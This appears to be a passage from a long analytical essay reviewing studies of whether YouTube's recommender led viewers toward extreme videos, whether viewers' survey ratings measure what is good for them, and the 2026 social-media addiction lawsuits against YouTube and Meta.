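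Tufekci's observations bear on step 3, and she inferred premise 2 from them. They don't show how often this happened to other people, or how often a jogging video just led to more jogging videos. She wrote that good data was hard to get.

Some of her evidence came from Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer who wrote a program to record YouTube's recommendations in the run-up to the 2016 election. Whether the program started from a pro-Clinton or a pro-Trump video, it was many times more likely to end up with a pro-Trump one. This finding is about political slant, and pro-Trump videos aren't necessarily extreme.

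Chaslot (2019), in *The Toxic Potential of YouTube’s Feedback Loop*, writes that he worked on the recommender from 2010 to 2011 and that one of his main tasks was to increase the time people spent on the site. He did this work before the March 2012 switch to watch time, while the main system, according to Goodrow, still maximized views. Both accounts may be right, since one engineer's task can differ from the whole system's objective. If so, Chaslot's inside knowledge is weak evidence about the years when watch time was the main measure. Google fired him in 2013, citing his performance, but he maintains that it was because he had pushed too hard for changes.

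He also proposed a mechanism for premise 2. In a 2018 interview with O'Reilly, a technology publisher, he said that a video that convinces people the media is lying will keep them on YouTube, because they stop going to other media. This is plausible, but the model that Covington and Adams described in 2016 counted only the minutes spent watching the recommended video. It couldn't have learned to rank a video higher for turning viewers away from newspapers over the following month. That effect could have influenced recommendations only indirectly, for instance if those viewers then watched more of everything on the site.

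Chaslot thought extreme videos would do worse if YouTube asked people whether they had enjoyed a video or found it helpful. He said the company didn't "even try" such alternatives, but by then it had been using surveys for at least a year. Surveys also might not have the effect he expected, because people who choose to watch a conspiracy video often like it.

For an April 2019 Bloomberg article, reprinted in the Daily Herald, Mark Bergen spoke to more than 20 current and former YouTube employees. He reported that managers worried about engagement had resisted staff who raised concerns about false and inflammatory videos. Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer who left Google in 2016, had proposed keeping borderline videos on the site but not recommending them. The proposal went to YouTube's head of policy, and the company rejected it, then adopted much the same idea about three years later.

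One of Bergen's findings bears directly on premise 2. In early 2018, an employee grouped "alt-right" videos into an imaginary category and found that its engagement ranked alongside that of music, sports and gaming, YouTube's most popular categories. This suggests that the videos mattered to the business. It doesn't show that an alt-right video held a given viewer longer than another political video would have, because a category's total engagement depends on how many videos it includes and how many people watch them. A person familiar with the executive team told Bergen that they didn't recall seeing the experiment.

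### YouTube's denial

In a New York Times interview in March 2019, Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, called it "purely a myth" that YouTube deliberately promoted radical videos, according to TheWrap. He denied that extreme content gets more engagement or watch time than other content, and added that the watch time it does get earns little because many advertisers avoid it.

YouTube published no figures on extreme videos to support this, only Goodrow's later result for tabloid videos. The point about advertisers concerns the company's motive. A ranking model trained on minutes watched doesn't distinguish minutes that earn money from those that don't, so it could recommend extreme videos even if the company lost money as a result.

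Mohan also said that the system took no account of how extreme a video was, and Gizmodo quotes him as saying that viewers were "equally" likely to move from extreme videos toward milder ones. The first claim doesn't support the second. YouTube's watch-time model had no input for padding either, yet it scored padded videos higher because people spent longer on them. If extreme videos held people longer, the model could learn to favor them from viewing records alone. When the interviewer pressed him about rabbit holes, Mohan said that moving toward the extreme was "not inevitable", which is a much weaker claim than saying that viewers were equally likely to move either way.

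### Commenters who moved to the alt-right

Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, a study formally published in 2020, looked for signs that viewers had moved toward extreme channels. YouTube's viewing records are private, so the researchers used comments, which anyone can read. They collected 72 million of them from 349 channels and sorted the political channels into three communities:

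- The "Intellectual Dark Web" consists of academics and podcast hosts who discuss controversial subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily holding extreme views.
- The "alt-lite" flirts with white supremacist ideas but denies supporting them.
- The "alt-right" openly supports such ideas, including a state for white people only.

They added 68 channels of ordinary media companies for comparison.

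They then checked whether people who had commented only on the two milder communities' videos later commented on alt-right videos. Of those who had commented only on the milder communities in 2017 and whom the researchers could still trace in 2018, about 12% had done so, more than 60,000 people. The figure was about 5% for people who had commented only on the ordinary media channels. Roughly 40% of alt-right commenters in 2018 had earlier commented only on the milder communities, while the share who had earlier commented only on the media channels never exceeded 6%.

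This is good evidence that many people added alt-right channels to what they watched. A comment doesn't prove agreement, but the researchers read 900 randomly chosen comments and only five criticized the video. However, they tracked movement in only one direction. Nobody in a starting group had commented on an alt-right video, so the share who had could only rise. The researchers didn't count people who left the alt-right for milder channels, which they would need to do to check Mohan's claim.

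It also can't explain why people moved. Someone who comments on alt-lite videos is probably more receptive to the alt-right than someone who comments on fashion magazines' videos, even without a recommender. To examine the recommender's role, the researchers collected over two million video recommendations and about 14,000 channel recommendations between May and July 2019, without using any viewing history. They then simulated a person who follows five recommendations at random.

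| Start | Goal | Via recommended channels | Via recommended videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alt-lite | Alt-right | 4% | 0.05% |
| Intellectual Dark Web | Alt-lite | 25% | 7% |

The channel figures come from lists of related channels that YouTube showed on a channel's page. The dispute is about video recommendations, and by following those, only about one simulated person in 2,000 got from the alt-lite to the alt-right. Even this is too high, because the video simulation left out recommendations that led outside the 349 channels, and those recommendations made up more than three-quarters of the total. But the comments run up to 2018, while the recommendations date from after the demotion of January 2019, so the recommender could have played a larger part when the commenters were moving to more extreme channels. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and draw no firm conclusion about the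 recommender's role.

### How people reach extreme videos

Browsing records show what people watched, including the great majority who never comment. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, a 2021 study led by Homa Hosseinmardi, used the records of more than 300,000 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019. If recommendations gradually led people to more radical videos, viewers should watch more of them as the months pass, or toward the end of a long session. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, a later paper by Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), reports that panel studies of this kind found neither pattern on average. People who watched radical videos on YouTube also tended to visit similar sites, which suggests that they were already interested in such material.

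According to *Deradicalizing YouTube* (2022), most people who watched far-right videos arrived from a search, the homepage or another website, rather than by following a chain of recommendations. But YouTube's homepage consists largely of recommendations, so counting it with search and outside links understates the recommender's share. Because most people watch no far-right videos, averages across the study's panel could also hide a small group whose viewing became more radical.

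*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) reports on 1,181 Americans who let a browser extension record their viewing in 2020. A small group accounted for most of the viewing of alternative and extremist channels. These people already scored high on measures of hostility toward women and Black people, and they often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. People who didn't subscribe rarely saw recommendations for these channels' videos.

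This is evidence against the idea that YouTube was recommending extreme videos to people who hadn't sought them out, at least in 2020. It is less informative about how the subscribers came to subscribe. Liu and colleagues point out that recommendations may have introduced them to the channels. Someone who found a channel through a recommendation in 2017 and subscribed would appear in the 2020 data as a person with a settled preference.

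### A hundred thousand automated accounts

Researchers can study recommendations apart from viewers' choices by using "sock puppets", automated accounts that pose as viewers. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues ran 100,000 of them for *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023). Each account watched 100 videos for 30 seconds apiece, all from one of five political groups ranging from "very left" to "very right". It then recorded its homepage and followed the Up Next suggestions from video to video, up to 20 deep.

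To place a video on the political scale, the researchers looked at who had shared it on Twitter. They counted the well-known left-wing accounts (*L*) and right-wing accounts (*R*) that those people followed, and calculated

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

which runs from −1 to +1. They called a video very right if its slant was at least 0.6.

Homepage recommendations largely matched what an account had watched. The first suggestion was a very-right video 65.5% of the time for very-right accounts, and a very-left video 58% of the time for very-left accounts. For accounts trained on centrist videos, it was a right or very-right video 44% of the time and a centrist one 30% of the time. This is clear evidence of a filter bubble and some evidence of a general lean to the right.

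The evidence for a rabbit hole was weaker. Very-right accounts saw 37% more very-right videos at the end of the trail than at the start, but the average slant of those videos rose only from 0.77 to 0.79. On the left, the average went from −0.75 to −0.79. However, a move toward more extreme videos might not change these averages much. The average for very-right accounts covered only very-right videos, so it had to lie between 0.6 and 1. The scale also measures how one-sided a video's audience is. If only conservatives shared a Republican senator's speech and a white supremacist's rant, both could score 0.9, and a trail from the first to the second would show no change in slant.

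The researchers therefore also checked recommendations against lists of 4,150 "problematic" channels, including conspiracy and white nationalist ones. The share of recommendations from these channels grew along the trail, most of all for very-right accounts, but never exceeded 2.5%. Even so, over 32% of all accounts and up to 40% of very-right ones met at least one. Critics and defenders of YouTube can each quote the figure that suits them, but the two are compatible. If each suggestion has a 2.5% chance of coming from a problematic channel, the chance of meeting at least one in 20 is

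1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%

The 30-second views may be a flaw. YouTube had long treated viewers who left that early as probably disappointed, so the accounts may have looked like people who disliked everything they opened. The accounts' viewing clearly did affect their recommendations, but a real enthusiast who watches to the end might affect theirs more.

### Bots that copy real viewers

In a study published in 2024, Hosseinmardi and colleagues tried to combine the advantages of automated accounts and real people. They chose 125 viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing had been recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. Of these histories, 93 came from people who watched a lot of far-right content. In early 2023, four bots watched the first 60 videos of each history, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the person's next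 60 videos. Of the other three, one picked the top sidebar suggestion, one picked a random sidebar suggestion, and one picked a random homepage suggestion.

The three bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the one that copied the person. The difference was small for centrist viewers, grew with the number of far-right videos in the history, and was large for the heaviest far-right viewers. Homepage recommendations were more moderate than those in the sidebar. The researchers also tested whether YouTube overreacts when someone watches several far-right videos in a row. After such a burst, the gap was, if anything, wider, with recommendations even less partisan relative to what the person went on to watch.

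They conclude that recommendations play "if anything, a moderating role", but the experiment shows only that the viewers in the study chose more partisan videos than YouTube typically offered them. It doesn't show what they would have watched without a recommender, because the copied histories include videos that people reached through recommendations. If one of ten suggestions on a page is extreme and a viewer always picks that one, a bot that chooses at random will pick it only one time in ten. The bot's viewing will be far more moderate than the person's, even though the person might never have found the extreme video if the recommender hadn't offered it.

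In a second experiment, which is easier to interpret, bots with a far-right history switched to copying a centrist viewer. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist ones, regardless of how long the bot's far-right history was. The homepage changed more slowly, and a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90. A viewer who wants to move away from far-right videos can therefore do so, but at five videos a day, clearing the sidebar would take about a week, and a few far-right videos would still appear on the homepage after more than two weeks.

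### Whether slanted recommendations change opinions

The studies of recommendations and viewing do not test step 4, because none of them measures what people believe before and after watching. Liu and colleagues measured this in four randomized experiments with 8,883 participants, on a site they built to look like YouTube. The videos were about gun control or the minimum wage, and the suggestions came from YouTube's own recommendation network.

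In three of the experiments, participants began with one video and then chose from four suggestions after each. The site offered some participants three videos on the same side as the last one and one on the other side, and offered others two of each. After up to five videos, participants answered questions about the policy, the opposing party and the news media. In the fourth, the researchers tested the rabbit hole directly by assigning people a sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more so.

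The slanted suggestions changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but had no substantial effect on their opinions. This null result is more convincing because the first video, which the researchers assigned, did affect the opinions of political moderates, so the experiment was able to detect a change in opinion.

Participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The stories of viewers being led to extreme videos involve months or years. In 2019, for example, the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose traced how one young man, Caleb Cain, had drifted into the alt-right through YouTube. Most Americans have also heard both sides on gun control and the minimum wage, the subjects of the experiments, so their views on these may be harder to change than their views on a conspiracy theory that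 is new to them. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out long-term effects or effects on a small, vulnerable group. But the experiments make a quick effect on viewers in general unlikely, especially since they used suggestions more slanted than YouTube's own.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Period of the data | What the researchers observed | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | Comments to 2018, recommendations in 2019 | Where people commented, and suggestions to accounts without a history | 3, 4 |
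| Hosseinmardi's 2021 study | 2016–2019 | What people watched | 3 |
| Chen, Nyhan and colleagues | 2020 | What people watched and what YouTube suggested to them | 3 |
| Haroon and colleagues | By early 2022 | Suggestions to trained accounts | 3 |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | 2021–2023 | Suggestions to bots with real histories | 3 |
| Liu and colleagues | Published in 2025 | Opinions after watching | 4 |

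Studies disagree partly because they use accounts with different watch histories. An account with no history gets recommendations that aren't based on past viewing. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022), an early version of Haroon and colleagues' study, cites two audits of this kind, in which 5% and 16% of the paths from moderate channels led to extreme ones. It argues that these audits probably underestimate the problem because they leave out personalization. Accounts trained on 100 videos from one political group exaggerate the effect of personalization, since few real people watch so narrowly.

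Researchers at New York University avoided both problems by asking people to log in to their own accounts and click on the suggestions they were assigned, more than 20 times in a row. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, the suggestions matched people's politics only modestly and leaned slightly to the right for everyone. Angwin, who interviewed the researcher Megan Brown for The Markup, concluded from the study that rabbit holes were less common than people had thought.

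A study's findings also depend on whether it counts what YouTube suggests or what people watch. If viewers ignore every extreme suggestion, an audit will find a problem that browsing records don't show. Reviews of the research can differ for a similar reason. *Systematic review*, a survey of studies of YouTube's recommendations, reports that six of seven studies implicated the recommender in "facilitating pathways" to extremist content. In one of them, viewers could get from an anti-extremist video to an extremist one in two clicks, though this doesn't show that many people do.

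The studies' labels differ even more. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues placed Joe Rogan's main channel, which had a billion views, in the Intellectual Dark Web, a category they treated as a possible gateway to extremism rather than as extremist. Haroon and colleagues counted that whole category as problematic, along with channels labeled "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative". Hosseinmardi and colleagues used a statistical cutoff on a left–right scale and gave every video on a channel the same score. *Systematic review* describes a browser-extension study, probably an early report from Chen and Nyhan's project, in which 9.2% of participants had watched a video from an extremist channel and more than twice as many, 22.1%, had watched one from a broader network that included conservatives and libertarians.

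None of the six studies tests the first two premises. Nobody outside YouTube has compared the watch time per impression of extreme and moderate videos, although the company has the records to do it. Auditors can't infer the objective from the recommendations either. Among the four invented videos, the conspiracy documentary ranks second by watch time and first by valued watch time, so an auditor who saw YouTube recommending it couldn't tell which of the two the site was maximizing.

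### What can be said about each period

Almost no evidence exists on whether YouTube recommended extreme videos from 2012 to 2015, when watch time had the most influence. There were also fewer extreme videos to recommend then. By mid-2015, fewer than half of the alt-right, alt-lite and Intellectual Dark Web channels that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied had posted a video, compared with 66 of the 68 media channels.

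There is good evidence that from 2016 to 2018 YouTube recommended conspiracy theories and extreme videos to people who hadn't looked for them. Tufekci's experience and Chaslot's records suggest this, as does a Wall Street Journal investigation that found far-right and far-left suggestions for people who watched fairly mainstream news. The audit by Faddoul and colleagues provides the best measurement, though only for the last months of 2018. Many commenters also moved to alt-right channels in these years, but browsing records from the same period show no general drift toward radical videos. The recommender may well have helped move some people toward extremism, as Cain said it did for him, but the evidence doesn't establish that it had this effect on viewers on average, or that watch time was the reason.

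The evidence since 2019 is much better, and it suggests that falling down a rabbit hole is not a common experience. YouTube recommends more of what partisans already like, but the videos become only slightly more extreme, and only a small share come from problematic channels. Hosseinmardi and colleagues state that their findings apply only to this later period, because outsiders can't rebuild the earlier system to test it. The recommender could be moderate in 2023 because the critics were wrong, or because they were right and YouTube fixed the problem.

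Research published in 2026 has mostly refined these findings. *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds* calls the algorithm's role contested and notes evidence of a shift toward mainstream media around 2019. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies* (2026) describes research that treats viewers' own preferences as the main influence after that date. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) extends the work to France but covers the 2022 presidential campaign, so it can't supply the missing evidence from before 2019.

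*The cultural ecology of social media* also finds no systematic push toward extremes, but draws attention to video creators. Political creators compete for like-minded audiences, and the site may reward those who are more provocative. An objective could therefore make YouTube more extreme by changing the creators viewers already follow, without leading any viewer from one video to a more extreme one. A bot that follows recommendations for a few days wouldn't detect this, nor would a study that gives each channel a fixed label.

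## Whether viewers' ratings capture what is good for them

A recommender that maximizes predicted survey ratings will give viewers what is good for them only if four claims are true:

1. A viewer's rating reports how much value they got from watching.
2. The ratings YouTube predicts match the ratings viewers would give.
3. Both of these remain true once the system tries to make predicted ratings as high as possible.
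4. The value a viewer gets is what a recommender should maximize.

The conspiracy documentary (D) is a problem for the fourth claim even if ratings are perfectly accurate, and YouTube demotes such videos for this reason. The other three claims can also fail, and the first is weaker than it appears.

### Five good videos and three too many

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) ask why people regret time they chose to spend online. They compare this behavior to a party guest eating a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may refill the bowl, thinking the guest loves chips, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. They thank Goodrow, among others, for comments.

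Their model treats a viewer as two decision makers, one impulsive and one reflective. If a video appeals to the impulsive side, the viewer goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. Four quantities matter:

- *v* is the average value of a video to the reflective side while it still wants to watch.
- *W* is the value of spending the same time on something else.
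- *q* is the chance, after each video, that the reflective side wants another.
- *p* is the chance that a video triggers the impulse to continue, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

If the viewer visits the site at all, the averages for one session are

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the videos the viewer wanted, and the second covers the extra ones, which add nothing and use up time. The table gives three invented cases with *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

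| Videos on offer | q | p | Videos wanted | Videos watched | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| More lasting interest | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 5 | 8 | 2 |

Both changes lengthen the session from five videos to eight, but one raises the viewer's net value and the other lowers it. An engineer who sees only session length can't tell the two changes apart. If *p* rises further, to 0.83, the viewer watches ten videos and gets no net value. Beyond that point the viewer's reflective side avoids the site, so engagement climbs as *p* rises and then drops to zero.

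Ratings could distinguish the two changes, depending on how people answer. In the moreish case, the last three videos add nothing, so a viewer who judges each video by whether it was worth the time would rate those three low, as Goodrow said he would have done with *Under Siege 2*. But a survey about a single video encourages people to judge its quality instead. Someone who should have gone to bed may still think the last three videos were well made and give them four stars. All eight would then count toward valued watch time, and the two changes would again look the same. YouTube hasn't published evidence on which way viewers tend to answer.

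Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking about whole sessions instead. If people watched eight videos but say they wanted to watch five, the difference of three equals *p*/(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.75. A company could also check how satisfaction changes with session length. In the model, it eventually falls as sessions get longer if *p* is greater than *q*, and eventually rises if *q* is greater. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend just minimizing regretted time, because people who never visit the site have no regretted time either.

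They also propose a different use for surveys. A company could use them to check whether engagement and satisfaction rise together for a given type of content, and rely on engagement only where they do. They prove that relying on engagement is nearly safe when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. It can fail even without impulsive viewing, as with the padded video about the dripping tap, or when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have been enough.

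The model is theoretical and doesn't estimate *p* for YouTube or any other site. It shows that regretted viewing and satisfied viewing can produce identical sessions, but it doesn't show that people regret much of what they watch on YouTube.

### What people say they want to see

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how far engagement and stated preferences differ on Twitter. In February 2023, for each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had chosen for that person and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

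The table shows how the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking differed from the newest ones. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the newest tweets varied.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
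| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. Yet participants liked the tweets it chose only slightly more than those in a plain list of recent tweets, and they liked its political choices less. This is good evidence that asking people provides information that their behavior doesn't. It supports YouTube's decision to use surveys, although Twitter's ranking predicted replies and retweets as well as time, and reading a tweet takes far less time than watching a video.

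Milli and colleagues then built a third list for each person, using the ten tweets they had most wanted to see out of about 20. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the ones Twitter had picked, but nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets written by the other side. The new list contained less hostility toward the reader's own side and about as much toward the reader's opponents.

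Readers' stated preferences may be sincere, since people can enjoy seeing their opponents attacked and want more of it. But a survey of readers doesn't measure the interests of the people being attacked. This objection to the fourth claim is separate from the one about false videos, because hostile tweets needn't contain falsehoods. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favoring the less hostile one, hostile content fell sharply and readers weren't shown more from their own side. A small adjustment for other people's interests may therefore take little away from readers.

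The third list is a limited guide to what a site ranked by ratings would look like. Each person had only about 20 tweets to choose from, and half of them came from Twitter's engagement ranking. If a larger pool included civil tweets from the other side, people might welcome them. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### Telling YouTube "Not interested"

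Dissatisfied viewers seem less likely to answer surveys, which casts doubt on the claim that predicted ratings match real ones. Viewers can also give feedback without a survey, through buttons such as "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel". How YouTube responds to these buttons is another test of whether it acts on what viewers say.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has run two projects on this question. In 2021 it published reports from volunteers about YouTube videos they regretted watching. Because the volunteers chose what to report, their reports give examples of regret but can't show how common it is.

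In a 2022 Mozilla experiment by Ricks and McCrosky, volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to each suggested video. When someone clicked it, the extension pressed one of YouTube's own buttons, chosen at random for that person. Later suggestions were least similar to the rejected videos for people assigned "Don't recommend channel". In surveys and interviews, participants generally found YouTube's controls ineffective and said that getting results took sustained effort.

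Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, point out two weaknesses in that design, which let participants keep watching videos like the ones they had rejected, or press YouTube's own buttons as well. They therefore ran a more controlled test in August 2022 with 139 automated accounts. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, antitheism, the political left or the political right. This raised the topic's share of the homepage from 2–11% to 20–37%. Each account then repeated a single action 40 times to try to get rid of the topic.

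They also surveyed American adults about the same buttons. The table combines the results. Only people who had used a button to remove unwanted suggestions rated how well it worked.

| Action | Change in the topic's share of the homepage | People who knew of the button | Rated effectiveness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | −88% | 56% | 3.4 |
| Delete from watch history | −77% | 51% | 3.8 |
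| "Don't recommend channel" | −49% | 35% | 4.1 |
| Dislike a watched video | −45% | 94% | 2.5 |
| Refresh the page only | +32% | – | – |

Repeatedly clicking "Not interested" removed nearly all videos on the unwanted topic from the homepage, so YouTube does respond to a viewer who objects persistently. No action significantly reduced the topic among the suggestions beside a video. But those suggestions depend mostly on the video being watched, and the test always used one on the unwanted topic, so this result is weaker evidence that YouTube ignores objections.

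People who had used "Don't recommend channel" thought it worked better than "Not interested", but tests with automated accounts showed the reverse. After an account blocked channels, those channels almost never came back, but other channels on the same topic filled 16% to 24% of the homepage. This may explain the difference, since a user would notice that the blocked channel had gone but might not connect its replacements with it.

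The 88% is probably higher than most people could expect, because the accounts had no other interests, watched nothing more on the topic and pressed the button up to 40 times in a row. Each figure for one action and one topic comes from only five accounts. Mozilla's volunteers behaved more like ordinary users, and their experience was worse. Since 44% of adults didn't know that "Not interested" existed, YouTube can't assume that viewers who don't press it approve of a video.

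### What happens when ratings become the target

When a system picks the videos with the highest predicted satisfaction, those predictions tend to be too high, even if nobody tries to game them. For example, 1,000 videos might each satisfy 70% of viewers, while a model's predictions are typically off by five percentage points in either direction. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest prediction will be about 86%, and around 160 videos will clear the 75% cutoff that Google's researchers used in their reward, although none of them should. The system would be choosing videos partly because it overestimated them. Better predictions reduce this effect but don't remove it.

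Creators may add to the problem by pursuing ratings, as they did with clicks and watch time. They could ask for five stars, flatter their audience or avoid telling fans anything unwelcome. They could also choose titles that put off people who would dislike the video, which would raise ratings and help viewers too. But ratings are harder to influence than clicks, because creators can't choose which viewers YouTube surveys and few of those viewers reply.

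This is reasoning about incentives, and there are few observations to test it against. YouTube doesn't publish the survey ratings of individual videos, so outsiders would struggle to detect a creator who had learned to raise ratings without making better videos. Mass-produced AI videos would make a good test, because a producer can easily try many versions and keep whatever works, but there are no reliable public figures on how viewers rate them. The best observed failure is the language model that began repeating "cat". Google's researchers could see that its answers were broken, whereas a video that earned high predicted ratings for the wrong reasons would look like any other popular video.

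A recommender might also raise ratings by changing what people like. A viewer might give match highlights five stars and sensational compilations two, then start giving the compilations four after months of watching them, even though they are no better than before. She is worse off by her old taste but not by her new one, and her ratings don't show which taste should count. A system that learns from long-term rewards could in theory favor such changes without any engineer intending it. The reinforcement-learning recommender that YouTube described in 2018 had little scope for this, because it added up rewards over only four to ten hours.

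So far, there is only weak evidence that ranking changes people over longer periods. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that changed users' feeds and found no significant effect on hostility between political parties up to three months later. Taste in videos may be easier to shift than political feelings. Such an experiment also can't detect changes that come through creators, because both the test group and the comparison group see whatever creators start to make.

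### Shorts and the missing choice

Viewers of Shorts don't choose each video before it starts. Since March 2025, YouTube has counted a public view each time a Short starts to play, with no minimum watch time, so a view no longer implies that anyone wanted to watch the video. YouTube now calls its older, stricter count "engaged views" and uses it to calculate creators' pay. The public count isn't evidence of what the ranking maximizes.

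Kleinberg and colleagues' model suggests why this matters. On an ordinary video page with autoplay turned off, viewers have to choose what to watch next, which interrupts the impulse from the last video. The page can still tempt them with thumbnails. If each one has a 10% chance of triggering an impulse, the chance that at least one of ten does so is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

With 20 thumbnails it is 88%. A feed like Shorts removes the interruption, so the viewer can go straight from one video to the next on the same impulse.

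Ratings can replace the missing click, but if viewers rate the clip and not the time they spent, high ratings become weaker evidence of a good session as videos get shorter. Someone who watches 60 half-minute clips and would give each one four stars has 30 minutes of valued watch time, even if they meant to stop after ten minutes. If they regret the last 40 clips as a group but no single one of them, a survey about one clip wouldn't record that regret, but a question about the whole half hour would.

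### Heavy viewing by minors

Impulse and reflection are most likely to conflict in children and teenagers, and the US lawsuits have made public some of what YouTube's staff wrote about these viewers. The campaign group Tech Oversight quotes a 2019 strategy paper in which staff wrote that encouraging more frequent daily use was "not well aligned" with their work on digital wellbeing. This is direct evidence that staff saw a conflict between a usage goal and viewers' interests. The group adds that the company "chose usage over health", but the quoted sentence doesn't record any decision.

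In an April 2018 presentation, YouTube researchers described autoplay and recommendations as "tricks to encourage binge-watching" and compared the effect of short videos to a "quick fix" of dopamine. Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025) reports that YouTube documents shown at an October hearing included a warning that people who watch videos to improve their mood quickly can become addicted. A parent's letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee quotes a 2018 Google document's estimate that one in five teenagers would qualify as addicted if psychiatrists' diagnostic criteria applied to watching gaming videos. The estimate is hypothetical and covers only gaming videos.

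The remark about mood is the most relevant to ratings. A teenager who puts on a video to feel better, and does, has good reason to give it five stars. The rating would be honest, and the system would learn to offer similar videos. If the harm comes from turning to YouTube every time they feel bad, it wouldn't appear in the rating of any one video.

According to the 2018 strategy document on screen time, teenage "night owls" were 88% more likely to have emotional and behavioral problems. Late viewing may cause such problems, but troubled teenagers may also sleep badly and watch videos because they are awake. None of the excerpts that Tech Oversight collected mention survey ratings. YouTube could compare the ratings teenagers give at midnight with those they give in the afternoon, or the ratings they give after two hours of watching with those they give after ten minutes, but it hasn't published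 any such comparison.

A Google spokesperson, quoted in an Independent report republished by Newswav, called the material "cherry-picked, decade-old excerpts" and argued that it proves staff look for problems in order to fix them. "Decade-old" is accurate for the 2012 note about "viewer addiction" but not for an August 2024 draft, in which managers of YouTube's products for young people wrote that "we fall behind most popular Social Media Platforms" in time limits for the app. The argument about fixing problems is fairer, since a company that never studied heavy use would have no such documents, but the fact that YouTube studied a problem doesn't show that it acted on it.

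Goodrow defended the billion-hour goal in court as a measure of value to users, according to Dinzeo. He also testified that YouTube would regard endless scrolling as a failure because people who scroll "get kind of frustrated", Channels TV reports. His reasoning is convincing for the homepage, where people scroll when they haven't found anything to watch. In Shorts, however, people swipe to get to the next video, so a long run of swipes may mean that the recommender is holding their attention.

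YouTube's lawyer, Luis Li, relied on the viewing records of the plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman who had started using the site at six. Fortune (2026) reports that she averaged 29 minutes a day over five years, including 1 minute and 14 seconds on Shorts, and that Li told jurors users could turn off or change every feature at issue. The Daily Journal adds that videos started by autoplay took up an average of 4 minutes and 9 seconds. The plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, compared autoplay to chips at a Mexican restaurant that keep coming before the customer can decide to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues had used much the same image.

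The averages are a reasonable response to the claim that YouTube was the main cause of her problems, but they can't rule out harmful use at particular times. Someone who watches almost three and a half hours every Saturday and nothing on other days also averages 29 minutes a day. An average over five years may also hide months of heavy viewing, including at ages when a child is least able to stop.

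The jury found against Meta and YouTube on March 25, 2026 (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). On June 9 the judge refused to set the verdict aside (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). By mid-July both companies had appealed, Meta first (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*). The case was the first of at least nine trials planned from thousands of claims in the same Los Angeles court (ABA Journal, *On witness stand, YouTube VP says his kids watch 5 to 6 hours daily*).

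A separate federal case combines complaints from hundreds of school districts and from state attorneys general. The plaintiffs want money and changes to the companies' business practices, according to The Markup (2026), and a trial was due to begin in Oakland in July 2026. In *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), six districts argue that YouTube and the other companies knew of the risks to students and failed to warn them, their parents or their schools. A company could lose on that claim even if its users rated every video highly, because the warning would cover the effects of months of heavy use on a young person, whereas YouTube surveys viewers about one video at a time.
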